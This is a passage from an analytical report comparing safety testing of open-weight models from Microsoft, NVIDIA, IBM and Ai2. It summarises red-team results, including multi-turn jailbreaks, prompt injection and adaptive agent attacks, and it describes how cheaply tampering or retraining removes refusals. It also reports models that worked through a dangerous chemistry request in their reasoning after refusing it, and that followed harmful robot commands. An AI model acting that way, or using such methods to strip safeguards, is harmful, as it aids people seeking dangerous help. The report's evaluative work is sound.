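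Ai2's method for choosing preferred answers is a likely explanation. For much of the data, Ai2 took the preferred answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family. This makes sense for teaching reasoning, since the stronger model usually reasons better, but Qwen 3 32B refuses few disguised harmful requests. Whenever it complied and the weaker model refused, the harmful answer would have been marked as preferred.

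Goodfire also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. The same method could reveal a more serious change that no benchmark covers.

The researchers then tested targeted changes to the data to restore the refusals without losing other improvements. Ai2's account gives no figures for how well the changes worked, and Ai2 has an interest in presenting its openness as useful. Deleting the worst examples may not be enough if thousands of others teach the same habit more weakly. Still, the researchers found a probable cause that Ai2 can fix in its next model, which is much stronger evidence than a general appeal to openness that outsiders find flaws.

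### Models released without safety training

Some of the models Ai2 publishes have not been through the safety training that teaches OLMo to refuse requests. They include the base models, intermediate versions, and the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

Ai2 gives several reasons for releasing them. In its announcement of Olmo 3, Ai2 argues that many useful changes, such as adding specialist knowledge, have to be made well before the end of training. RL-Zero lets researchers study reinforcement learning on a model whose earlier training data they can inspect. Ai2 points out that other models' training data may already contain the answers to a test, which can make a useless training method appear to work. Olmicro is for researchers with little computing power. Ai2 says the smallest Olmicro model takes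 about a day to train on one machine with eight graphics chips.

To measure what safety training achieves, researchers need to compare the trained model with a copy from before that training. Microsoft didn't publish such a copy for Phi-3, but researchers can make this kind of comparison at every stage of Olmo 3's training.

Ai2's model cards for OLMo refer users to its Responsible Use Guidelines, describe the models as intended for research and education, and warn that users can prompt them to produce harmful content. The guidelines do little to stop someone who means harm, and the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't limit use to research.

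Full openness could also help people who want a model without safeguards. They could take the base model, delete the three safety datasets from the published training data and train it on the rest with Ai2's code. The resulting model would have most of Olmo's skills but would never have learned to refuse. To get such a model from Phi or Granite, they would have to assemble their own training data or weaken the refusals in the finished model.

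This objection is correct, but it probably matters little in practice. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, so they evidently don't need a complete recipe. Repeating Olmo's post-training would also be more work than altering the finished model. The greater concern is what the base model knows, since it hasn't been trained to refuse requests for that knowledge. For a model as capable as Olmo 3, the added risk is likely low because stronger open-weight models are available. This argument would be weaker for the much larger models that Ai2's new training system can handle.

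Ai2 could measure this risk more directly. Its test suite for base models has groups for mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, but none for safety. The suite already includes multiple-choice medical exams, so adding WMDP would be simple. Ai2 could also run WMDP on the intermediate versions to see when the knowledge appears and which data might be responsible.

### Whether a non-profit should meet the same standard

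Ai2 estimates that training Olmo 3 32B for 56 days on 1,024 chips would cost $2.75 million at market prices. Microsoft and NVIDIA can afford far more. A rule requiring every developer to hire biologists and professional hackers for each release could take a large share of Ai2's budget and might end some of its research releases. Losing those releases would also hurt the public, because Ai2's data and tests help other people study safety.

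But a nonprofit's model can do as much harm as a company's, for example by giving someone dangerous medical advice. So it makes sense to expect the same inexpensive tests from every developer and to take budgets into account only for the expensive ones. If an inexpensive test of OLMo gave a worrying result, Ai2 could ask a government institute or a larger partner for help, or delay releasing the weights until it had an answer.

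Cost is not a good reason to leave out the inexpensive tests. The ten safety tests contain 13,379 prompts, so running each three times produces about 40,000 answers. Even at 2,000 tokens an answer, that is about 80 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the 5.5 trillion on which Ai2 pretrained the 32B model. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000 at Ai2's price of $2 per chip-hour. Testing the base models for dangerous knowledge would cost a small fraction of that, and deciding in advance which score would delay a release would take only staff time.

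## Tests by outsiders after release

Anyone can repeat Ai2's safety tests on OLMo, but outsiders mostly run their own tests and prefer better-known models. They have tested Phi-4 many times and Nemotron increasingly often, but Granite and OLMo rarely. Phi and Nemotron usually do about as well as open models from larger programmes, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. However, persistent attackers get past their safeguards much more often than single-prompt tests suggest.

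### Cisco's test of eight open models

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested Phi-4 and seven other open-weight models for Cisco, which sells networking and security products. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, chosen at random from a private collection. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, attack each model in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo used five strategies to pursue 96 harmful goals, adapting to the replies. It also judged whether each attack had achieved its goal.

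Phi-4 failed on 6.35% of the single prompts (about 65), tying OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for the lowest rate. Its failure rate in the conversations was 54.20%, the fourth lowest. Rates for the other models ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were both above 86%.

Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all the models. If they divided these evenly, each model had about 62, and Phi-4's rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The order of Phi-4, GLM-4.5-Air (48.36%) and gpt-oss-20b (39.66%) is therefore uncertain, but the gap between Phi-4's two rates is too large to be due to chance.

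Cisco attributes Gemma's low rate to Google's emphasis on safety. Another possible reason is that Gemma 3 1B is tiny. An attack counted as a success only if it achieved its goal, so a model that couldn't do what the attacker wanted would have looked safe.

Cisco ran the tests with its own commercial product and recommends professional security tools, so alarming results are good for its business. That is a reason to be cautious about the overall failure rates, but Cisco has no obvious motive to favour Phi-4 over Llama.

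### The Anti-Defamation League's ten prompts

ADL's *The Safety Divide* reports a test of 17 open models by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its researchers wrote ten prompts on subjects such as Holocaust denial, explosives and untraceable guns, and ran each one ten times per model. Software searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, for phrases typical of evasion, such as "for educational purposes only", and for harmful keywords. People also reviewed some answers. The three rates produced a score:

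score = r × refusal rate + e × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − r − e) × (1 − harmful rate).

The weights r and e varied by prompt, and refusals counted most for the most dangerous requests.

Phi-4 had the best score, 84 out of 100, and refused 63% of the time. Gemma 3 had the worst, at 57, although a small version of Gemma 3 had done best in Cisco's test conversations. ADL left gpt-oss-20b out of most of the results because it had scored 99 by refusing almost everything.

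The closed model GPT-5 scored only 75, below Phi-4. ADL suggests this is partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of refusing. If so, the score measures reluctance to answer more than safety. The harmful keywords include "racist", so an answer explaining why a claim is racist could lower a model's score. ADL acknowledges that its method can miss context and calls the study exploratory.

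The study contains some evidence that Phi improved, but only from one prompt. The smallest Phi-3 gave nonsensical answers to it and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 repeated stereotypes, while Phi-4 either refused or suggested less hateful content. ADL doesn't claim steady progress.

### AILuminate grades for Phi and OLMo

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI. Each test is a single prompt, written as if by a malicious or vulnerable user with little or moderate knowledge. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including weapons, self-harm, hate and unqualified medical advice. Version 1.1 has 12,000 private test prompts in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. A group of specially tuned models judges the answers.

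The grades compare each system with a reference based on the two safest open-weight models under 15 billion parameters. If the reference gives 100 unacceptable answers, a system that gives 50 to 150 is "Good", one that gives fewer than 50 is "Very Good", and one that gives more than 300 is "Poor".

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems. Phi-3.5-MoE got "Very Good", as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Phi-3.5-mini got "Good", as did GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. MLCommons tested both Phi models in English through a hosted service, which may have had filters that a downloaded copy lacks. But it also tested Phi-3.5-mini in French without any external safeguards, and the model again got "Good".

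The July 2024 version of Ai2's OLMo 7B was the only system graded "Poor". The grade is good evidence that this model's safety training was weak, but it provides little evidence about OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which came out later.

NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 49B Nemotron Super met the conditions for inclusion but has no grade. MLCommons lists it among systems whose providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be left out. NVIDIA later argued in its July 2026 open letter that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities, but this argument is less convincing because the company kept one of its models out of a public comparison.

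AILuminate doesn't test long conversations. MLCommons tested 39 models with a separate jailbreak benchmark and found that none did as well under attack as on ordinary safety prompts. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the results without naming the models, so a company can't use them to choose between Phi and Granite.

### Ubicloud's study of Nemotron 3 Ultra

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares three large open-weight models with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from Superagent.sh. It has two stages:

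1. The testers ran public benchmarks in five areas: harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, protection of private data, and faithfulness to source documents. These contained 2,565 test items in total, and each benchmark used its own grading method.
2. An AI agent based on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 used the first results to look for weaknesses. It invented attacks and changed its approach when one failed. A success counted only if it worked again and survived a review for false alarms.

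In the first stage, Nemotron scored 93.55 out of 100, almost the same as Claude's 94.95. In the second, 31 of 63 attacks on Nemotron succeeded, compared with 6 of 60 on Claude. Nemotron's score fell to 50.2 and Claude's to 90.0. Nemotron resisted 10 of 12 jailbreak attempts but only 1 of 12 prompt injections, although it had scored 99.4 for prompt injection on the public benchmarks.

Some of the difference comes from a stricter definition of failure in the second stage, where the testers also read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Nemotron refused one dangerous chemistry request in its answer but worked through it in its reasoning. A company can reduce this risk by hiding the reasoning from its customers, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can read it. The stricter definition is therefore the right one for deliberate misuse.

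The study is better evidence that Nemotron has these weaknesses than of how often attackers would find them. The agent chose only about a dozen attacks for each area, and Ubicloud warns against reading the results as a precise ranking. The study recommends purpose-built guardrails and presents them as a possible next step, which gives its backers a reason to emphasise the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, which came first, also helped to run and write the study, though a different model carried out the attacks.

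The testers used Claude through Anthropic's service, so its advantage may not come only from its training. Ubicloud thinks safeguards around the model probably explain much of the difference, but the study didn't test this.

### Other 2026 benchmarks and the results by family

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small open models on 250 prompts each. Phi-4's failure rate and rank depended on how harmful answers were judged and defined. The researchers counted 20.0% of its answers as at least partly harmful, the third-lowest rate. With a simpler rule-based judge, the figure was 11.2%. Only 2.8% of its answers were fully harmful, but that was the second-highest rate.

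Outsiders have tested Granite less. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 5.5% of harmful requests succeeded on Granite 4.1 8B without a jailbreak, and an average of 46.0% succeeded across six attack methods. The researchers were testing their own defence, so a weak starting model made it look more effective. After further training with their method, the average fell to 1.9%, the model's general ability score stayed the same, and it refused fewer harmless prompts. IBM could therefore probably have made this model much more resistant to known attacks with little loss of usefulness.

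In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke medical ethics. It judged that more than 80% of Phi-4-mini's responses did. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly slightly raised that share.

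F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) rank models by how well they resist common attacks and, separately, multi-step attacks. F5 sells AI security testing. On common attacks, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 83.68 in July and 94.65 in August, the highest score in both months among models not made by Anthropic. This fits Nemotron's good results in Ubicloud's first stage, but not its poor results in the second.

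F5's scores can also become outdated quickly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Phi-4 scored 94.25 in the first edition of the common-attacks index, in February 2025. By December its score was 76.20. Phi-4's published weights hadn't changed, but F5 had changed its tests, adding at least one new type of attack in October. Neither Phi nor Nemotron appears in a later F5 Labs top ten.

| Model | Tester | Test and judge | Result |
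|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Chang and colleagues | 1,024 prompts; conversations judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.35% and 54.20% of attacks succeeded |
| Phi-4 | ADL | 10 prompts, 10 times each; keywords and some human review | 84 out of 100 |
| Phi-4 | *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* | 250 prompts; two judges | 20.0% at least partly harmful, or 11.2% under the simpler rules |
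| Phi-4-mini | Nakao and Takemoto | 270 robot instructions; GPT-5.4 | More than 80% violations |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Phi-3.5-mini | MLCommons | Private single prompts; several models | Very Good and Good |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Ubicloud | 2,565 benchmark items, then 63 adaptive attacks; various graders | 93.55, then 50.2, out of 100 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | F5 Labs | Common attacks, updated over time | 83.68 in July, 94.65 in August |
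| Granite 4.1 8B | *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | Harmful requests with and without six attack methods | 46.0% and 5.5% succeeded |
| OLMo 7B, July 2024 | MLCommons | Private single prompts; several models | Poor |

Each tester chose different prompts and defined failure differently, so readers can use the percentages to compare models only within a single study.

None of the studies in the table covers Olmo 3, Granite 4.2, Nemotron 3.5 or Microsoft's Fara models. Scale AI, which did test Nemotron 3.5, is NVIDIA's partner. Cisco's current leaderboard includes three versions of Phi-4 and four Nemotron models, but no Granite or OLMo. These gaps support the earlier warning that publishing weights allows outside testing but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

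### Developer and outsider scores side by side

| Model | Developer's result | Outsider's result | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Microsoft: 7.3% on its jailbreak benchmark | Cisco: 6.35% on single prompts, 54.20% in conversations | Attacker, prompts and judge |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft: 3.75% harmful answers in English | Nakao and Takemoto: more than 80% violations | System prompt and definition of harm |
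| Granite | IBM: 0.03% of jailbreaks succeeded, with Granite Guardian | *Fail-Closed Alignment*: 46.0% for Granite 4.1 8B | Guard model, version and attacks |

Microsoft's 7.3% for Phi-4 looks close to Cisco's single-prompt result, but this may be a coincidence. Microsoft's benchmark also used a simulated user over several turns, so the number of turns can't fully explain why Cisco's multi-turn rate was so much higher. Cisco's attacker had a fixed harmful goal and kept changing its approach to reach it, which is a harder test of a model's safeguards.

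Cisco's judge was also older and probably less accurate than the GPT-4o that Microsoft used. But judging errors are unlikely to account for most of the gap. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flags the same share of harmless conversations for every model. That share can't be much more than 25.86%, because this was the total it flagged for Gemma. Even if it was that high, and the judge caught every harmful conversation, the true rate for Phi-4 would be

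(0.542 − 0.2586) ÷ (1 − 0.2586) ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

If the judge wrongly flagged fewer conversations or missed some harmful ones, the true rate would be higher. Cisco's result is therefore strong evidence that Phi-4 is much weaker against a persistent attacker than Microsoft's 7.3% suggests. Microsoft's red team had found a similar weakness in Phi-3.5 but didn't publish a rate.

The two Phi-4-mini results measure different behaviour. Microsoft tested the model as a chatbot, while Nakao and Takemoto told it in a system prompt that it was controlling a robot and listed the actions it could take. An instruction to ignore an alarm contains no hateful or violent language, so a model trained mainly to recognise such language may obey it. Microsoft's score may be accurate for chat, but it was a poor guide to the model's behaviour when controlling a robot.

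The Granite comparison is the least exact because the tests probably used different versions of the model. However, the outside researchers attacked Granite without Guardian, so their figure is more relevant to misuse of a downloaded copy.

No similar comparison is possible for the other two families. The main results table for Nemotron 3.5 Super has no safety benchmark, and MLCommons graded a version of OLMo that Ai2's recent reports don't cover.

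### Whether the gap is between open and closed models

Phi matched or beat most open models from larger programmes in the Cisco, ADL and AILuminate tests. In Ubicloud's second stage, Nemotron scored a little below Kimi K2.6 (58.1) but well above DeepSeek V4 Pro (35.3). The old version of OLMo did much worse than its competitors. Granite was covered by a single study of one version, which isn't enough to judge how it compares.

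Size and age seem to matter more than the developer. Nakao and Takemoto found that, among 45 open-weight models, larger and newer ones broke the rules less often. Once they accounted for both, the model family explained almost none of the remaining difference, but they covered only four families, so this is weak evidence about developers in general. The finding is still a warning about small models, because developers usually cite limited ability as a reason for less testing, and the smaller models here tended to behave worse.

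The larger gap was between open and closed models. Nakao and Takemoto report a median violation rate of 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for closed ones. Cisco also measured higher attack success rates for open models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with conversations that adapted to the model's replies. The median attack success rate was 16.20%, compared with about 67% for the eight open models in Cisco's earlier study. The attacks and dates differed, so the comparison is rough.

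There are many exceptions. Rates for the closed models in Conley and Chang's study ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 73.35%, had a higher rate than Phi-4 did in the earlier study. One closed model's rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% when the testers turned on its reasoning mode, an effect Scale AI also found in Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In *aiXamine* (2026), the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored higher on resistance to adversarial prompts than every closed model except Gemini 3.

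Providers of closed models may also run filters that help their models in these tests. Counting the filters is fair when someone is choosing between a hosted service and a downloaded model, because they are part of the service. But a better score for the hosted service doesn't necessarily mean that its developer trained the model more carefully.

### From attack success to real harm

An attack counts as successful if a judge objects to the answer, even if the answer wouldn't help anyone cause harm. In ADL's test, Gemma 3 gave addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops, but nearly all of the addresses were wrong. Answering was still a fault, because a more accurate model that answered the same requests would be dangerous.

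A low overall failure rate can also understate the danger, because a model that refuses most requests can still give one correct, dangerous answer that is hard to find elsewhere. IBM's AttaQ average can similarly hide one serious weakness. Cisco's leaderboard has categories for nuclear threats, pirated songs and vulgarity, so two models could have the same overall rate even if one failed mainly on songs and the other on weapons.

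Neither Cisco nor ADL measured marginal risk. To do so, they would have had to ask experts whether the answers were correct and compare what people could do with and without the model.

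## Tests of models whose safeguards have been removed

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a test that asked for long written answers about biological threats, because it refused to answer. The paper also reports that the model scored higher than human experts after OpenAI trained it further. The score of zero was accurate for the version that OpenAI released, but anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model.

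None of the safety reports from Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and Ai2 discussed so far includes a test of a model whose safeguards have been removed. The evidence on what such tests can reveal comes from other developers' models, mostly Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Why a refusal score sets no upper limit

If a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, its developer can judge the harm it could do only from the two answers it gave, and does not learn what the other 98 would have contained. Tse and colleagues therefore treat the results of ordinary prompt-and-answer tests as a lower bound on the harm a model could do in the worst case. They consider it necessary to test a model's capabilities after hostile retraining before releasing its weights.

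Tampering can usually remove a model's safeguards. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. It excluded any altered model that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, since a compliant model is little use to an attacker if it is no longer capable. Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective method, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters and five whose makers had added special defences against tampering.

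The 21 models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Phi, Granite, Nemotron and OLMo could differ, but their developers describe the same general methods of safety training, so their refusals probably wouldn't last much longer.

An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July whose labels indicate that their safeguards have been removed. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face gives it a direct interest in what happens to these models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a 2026 pilot benchmark in which two such models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

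Refusal scores are still useful for predicting what ordinary users will see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. A developer therefore needs to test the model both with its safeguards in place, for ordinary users, and with them removed, for attackers.

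### Measuring the safety gap

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published free software for the second kind of test in July 2025. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = dangerous knowledge × willingness to comply.

The safety gap is this score after someone removes the safeguards minus the score before. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about dangerous subjects correctly and complies with 10% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If tampering raises its compliance to 95% and leaves its accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the gap is 0.51.

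The test has four steps:

1. Measure knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Ai2 also uses. The software checks which of the four answers the model finds most probable, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused in words.
2. Measure compliance with 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another model judges whether each reply complies.
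3. Remove the safeguards, either by further training or by editing the weights directly, and repeat both measurements.
4. Ask the altered model harmless trivia questions to see whether its answers have become worse.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to five Llama 3 models and five Qwen 2.5 models. The biology results for the smallest and largest Llama models illustrate the pattern. The last row gives the results if both reached 95%, the highest compliance rate found after tampering.

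| | Llama 3, 1B | Llama 3, 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions answered correctly | About 55% | About 85% |
| Effective dangerous capability as released | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 |
| Effective dangerous capability at 95% compliance | 0.52 | 0.81 |

As released, the two models look equally safe. The larger one scores far higher on the knowledge tests but also refuses more reliably, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A developer who tested only the released versions could not tell which one needed closer study. Removing the safeguards barely changed the knowledge scores, which suggests that Meta's safety training had mainly taught the models to withhold information they had learned.

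Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude, because WMDP's questions are mostly harmless in themselves. A better test would pair realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous.

Guessing also inflates the scores of weak models. A model that knew nothing would still get 25% of the questions right, so at 95% compliance it would score 0.24. One way to correct for this is to count only the share of the possible improvement over guessing:

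(0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 for the 1B model, and (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.80 for the 405B model.

On this scale, the larger model's knowledge score is twice the smaller model's, whereas its raw score is about one and a half times as high.

### Whether small models can have lighter tests

The gap widened with size in both families, which supports testing small models less. Tampering also seems to damage small models more. After further training to remove safeguards, the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions usually became 10 to 30 percentage points worse, and the loss was smaller in larger models. Similarly, when Hossain and colleagues allowed tampering to reduce a model's general ability by a fifth rather than a tenth, harmfulness rose especially sharply for two small Qwen models, so the most compliant versions of these models were also less competent. However, editing the weights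 directly did little harm to answer quality at any size in FAR.AI's tests, so an attacker can often avoid this loss.

But the 1B model's score of 55% is well above chance, and size doesn't reliably predict a model's knowledge. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, for example, scored higher on WMDP than the OLMo 2 model of the same size. A developer that skipped the test because an earlier 7B model had scored poorly would have missed the increase.

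Small models can also look things up. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with little knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them effectively once it was given a relevant textbook or paper. They know of no direct test of whether a model that lacks such knowledge but has a search engine can match one that has it on complex real tasks. Microsoft suggested adding a search engine to Phi-3-mini to make up for its poor recall of facts. Testing a small model's knowledge without search could therefore understate the risk of products that people build with it.

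Refusal training changes only the second number in FAR.AI's formula. Developers can lower the first by removing dangerous material before pretraining, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing post-training. In the study's own models, which work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text, retraining on the removed data restored almost all of the lost ability. Larger models took more computing to retrain, so filtering may protect the smallest models least. An attacker would also need suitable data, which may be hard to get for some subjects.

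A developer of a small model could start with a quick version of the test that requires no tampering. If the developer assumes that users will remove every refusal, compliance is 1 and the formula reduces to the knowledge score. For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, Ai2's published result gives a score of about 0.67. If the score is high, the developer would need to run harder tests, including one of whether retraining can add abilities that the released model lacks.

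### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger of the two models could be made. Wallace and colleagues first trained it to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity by training it on specialist data and teaching it to use a web browser or a computer terminal.

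The imagined attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker would be much more capable than the chatbot users Microsoft's red team imitated for Phi-3.

| Area | What the tests measured | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | Practical laboratory knowledge, finding errors in protocols, troubleshooting and long answers about threats | One point above OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
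| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Knowledge of pathogens, molecular biology and virology | About equal to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Hacking competitions and attacks on five simulated networks | Below o3 overall |

The argument for release started from o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, which gave OpenAI some reason to think it was below the threshold too. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without retraining or browsing. Wallace and colleagues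 concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't advance the frontier much. They said their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with open models was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't retrain the others or give them the same tools. If it had, their worst-case scores would probably have been higher, and the risk added by gpt-oss lower. This strengthens OpenAI's case about marginal risk, but it doesn't reduce the absolute risk of having several such models available.

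The more serious limitation is that OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the training methods and data of mid-2025, but the weights will remain available as both improve. A retrained gpt-oss connected to the agent software of late 2026 might do better than it did in the study. The comparison with o3 is also out of date.

The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the training data from several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. If OpenAI had reported only that it filtered the data, readers might have assumed that the filter worked.

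### METR's review of the method

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's plans for the study before the release. It made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth.

An early version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, had overestimated how well models did. In response to the review, OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added training data that resembled this test more closely. These changes mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten human experts. METR also regarded o3 as close to the High threshold, so a result no better than o3's was less reassuring than it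 sounds.

OpenAI only partly addressed METR's recommendation that it provide clear criteria for rating a model "High". It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, its reasons for choosing them or how it had registered them. If the thresholds existed before the tests, the study could have stopped the release, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that they did.

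METR's role was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions didn't change. The review is good evidence that OpenAI tried reasonably hard to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, but it does little to show that the release decision was right.

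### How few developers run these tests

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests done before release. Two months later, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) published a wider review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, through RAND, a US research organisation. They proposed evaluation approaches designed for the particular risks of open weights, then compared them with how developers had evaluated 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all of approaches 1 to 4, and most met none of them.

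These totals don't identify individual developers, so they don't show how Phi, Nemotron, Granite or OLMo did. RAND's review also isn't fully independent of the other evidence here, because Stephen Casper co-wrote it, the TamperBench paper and the survey that singled out gpt-oss.

In July, Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it says are not the most capable at the frontier. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, early access for four outside organisations and a study that used retraining to assess worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI tested for weapons and hacking abilities, and Scale AI for general misuse. Thinking Machines' model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, adds that the company estimated hidden capabilities using versions whose refusals it had suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling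 added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

Microsoft reached the same conclusion about Phi-3, but Thinking Machines had tested what its model, Inkling, could do without refusals. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing capabilities easier to misuse. A developer of small models that run on a phone could ask the same question.

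Of the four developers, Ai2 has come closest to testing what its models could do without safeguards. It publishes WMDP scores, and anyone can test its base models, which were never trained to refuse requests. But it hasn't combined these into an estimate of what OLMo could do after tampering. Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM may have run such tests privately, but people deciding whether to trust the models can't use unpublished results.

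### Whether cost excuses a small developer

Computing costs can't justify leaving out the basic test. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that further training on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%. The Phi, Granite and OLMo models discussed here are smaller, with at most 32 billion parameters.

Staff time costs more than computing. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, which summarizes work by Mougan and colleagues on proportionate testing, counts computing, development effort and disruption to a release as parts of a test's burden. The estimates below use Ai2's price of $2 per chip-hour and assume that an engineer costs $100 an hour.

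| Test | Assumptions | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only, assuming no refusals | One day of staff time | $800 |
| Safety gap with one or two removal methods | Eight chips for a day, two weeks of staff time | $8,400 |
| Nine kinds of tampering with 40 trials each, as Hossain and colleagues ran | 360 trials of two chip-hours, four weeks of staff time | $17,400 |
| Retraining with the full budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker | Seven figures for computing alone | More than $1 million |

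The last test would cost more than a third of the $2.75 million that Ai2 estimates for training Olmo 3 32B, which is too much to demand for every OLMo release. The first two together would cost about 0.3% of that amount. Microsoft and NVIDIA could afford all four, so for them, whether the last one is justified depends on how capable the particular model is.

A small developer may also lack people who can tell a correct answer about pathogens from a plausible wrong one. Multiple-choice tests avoid most of that problem because they come with answers. For harder questions, the developer could give outside specialists early access, as Thinking Machines did. But Thinking Machines has far more money than most non-profits, so Ai2 may not be able to pay for the same help. A non-profit can still run the basic test, as FAR.AI did when it used eight chips to measure the safety gap for ten models built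 by other developers.

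## Company commitments and legal thresholds

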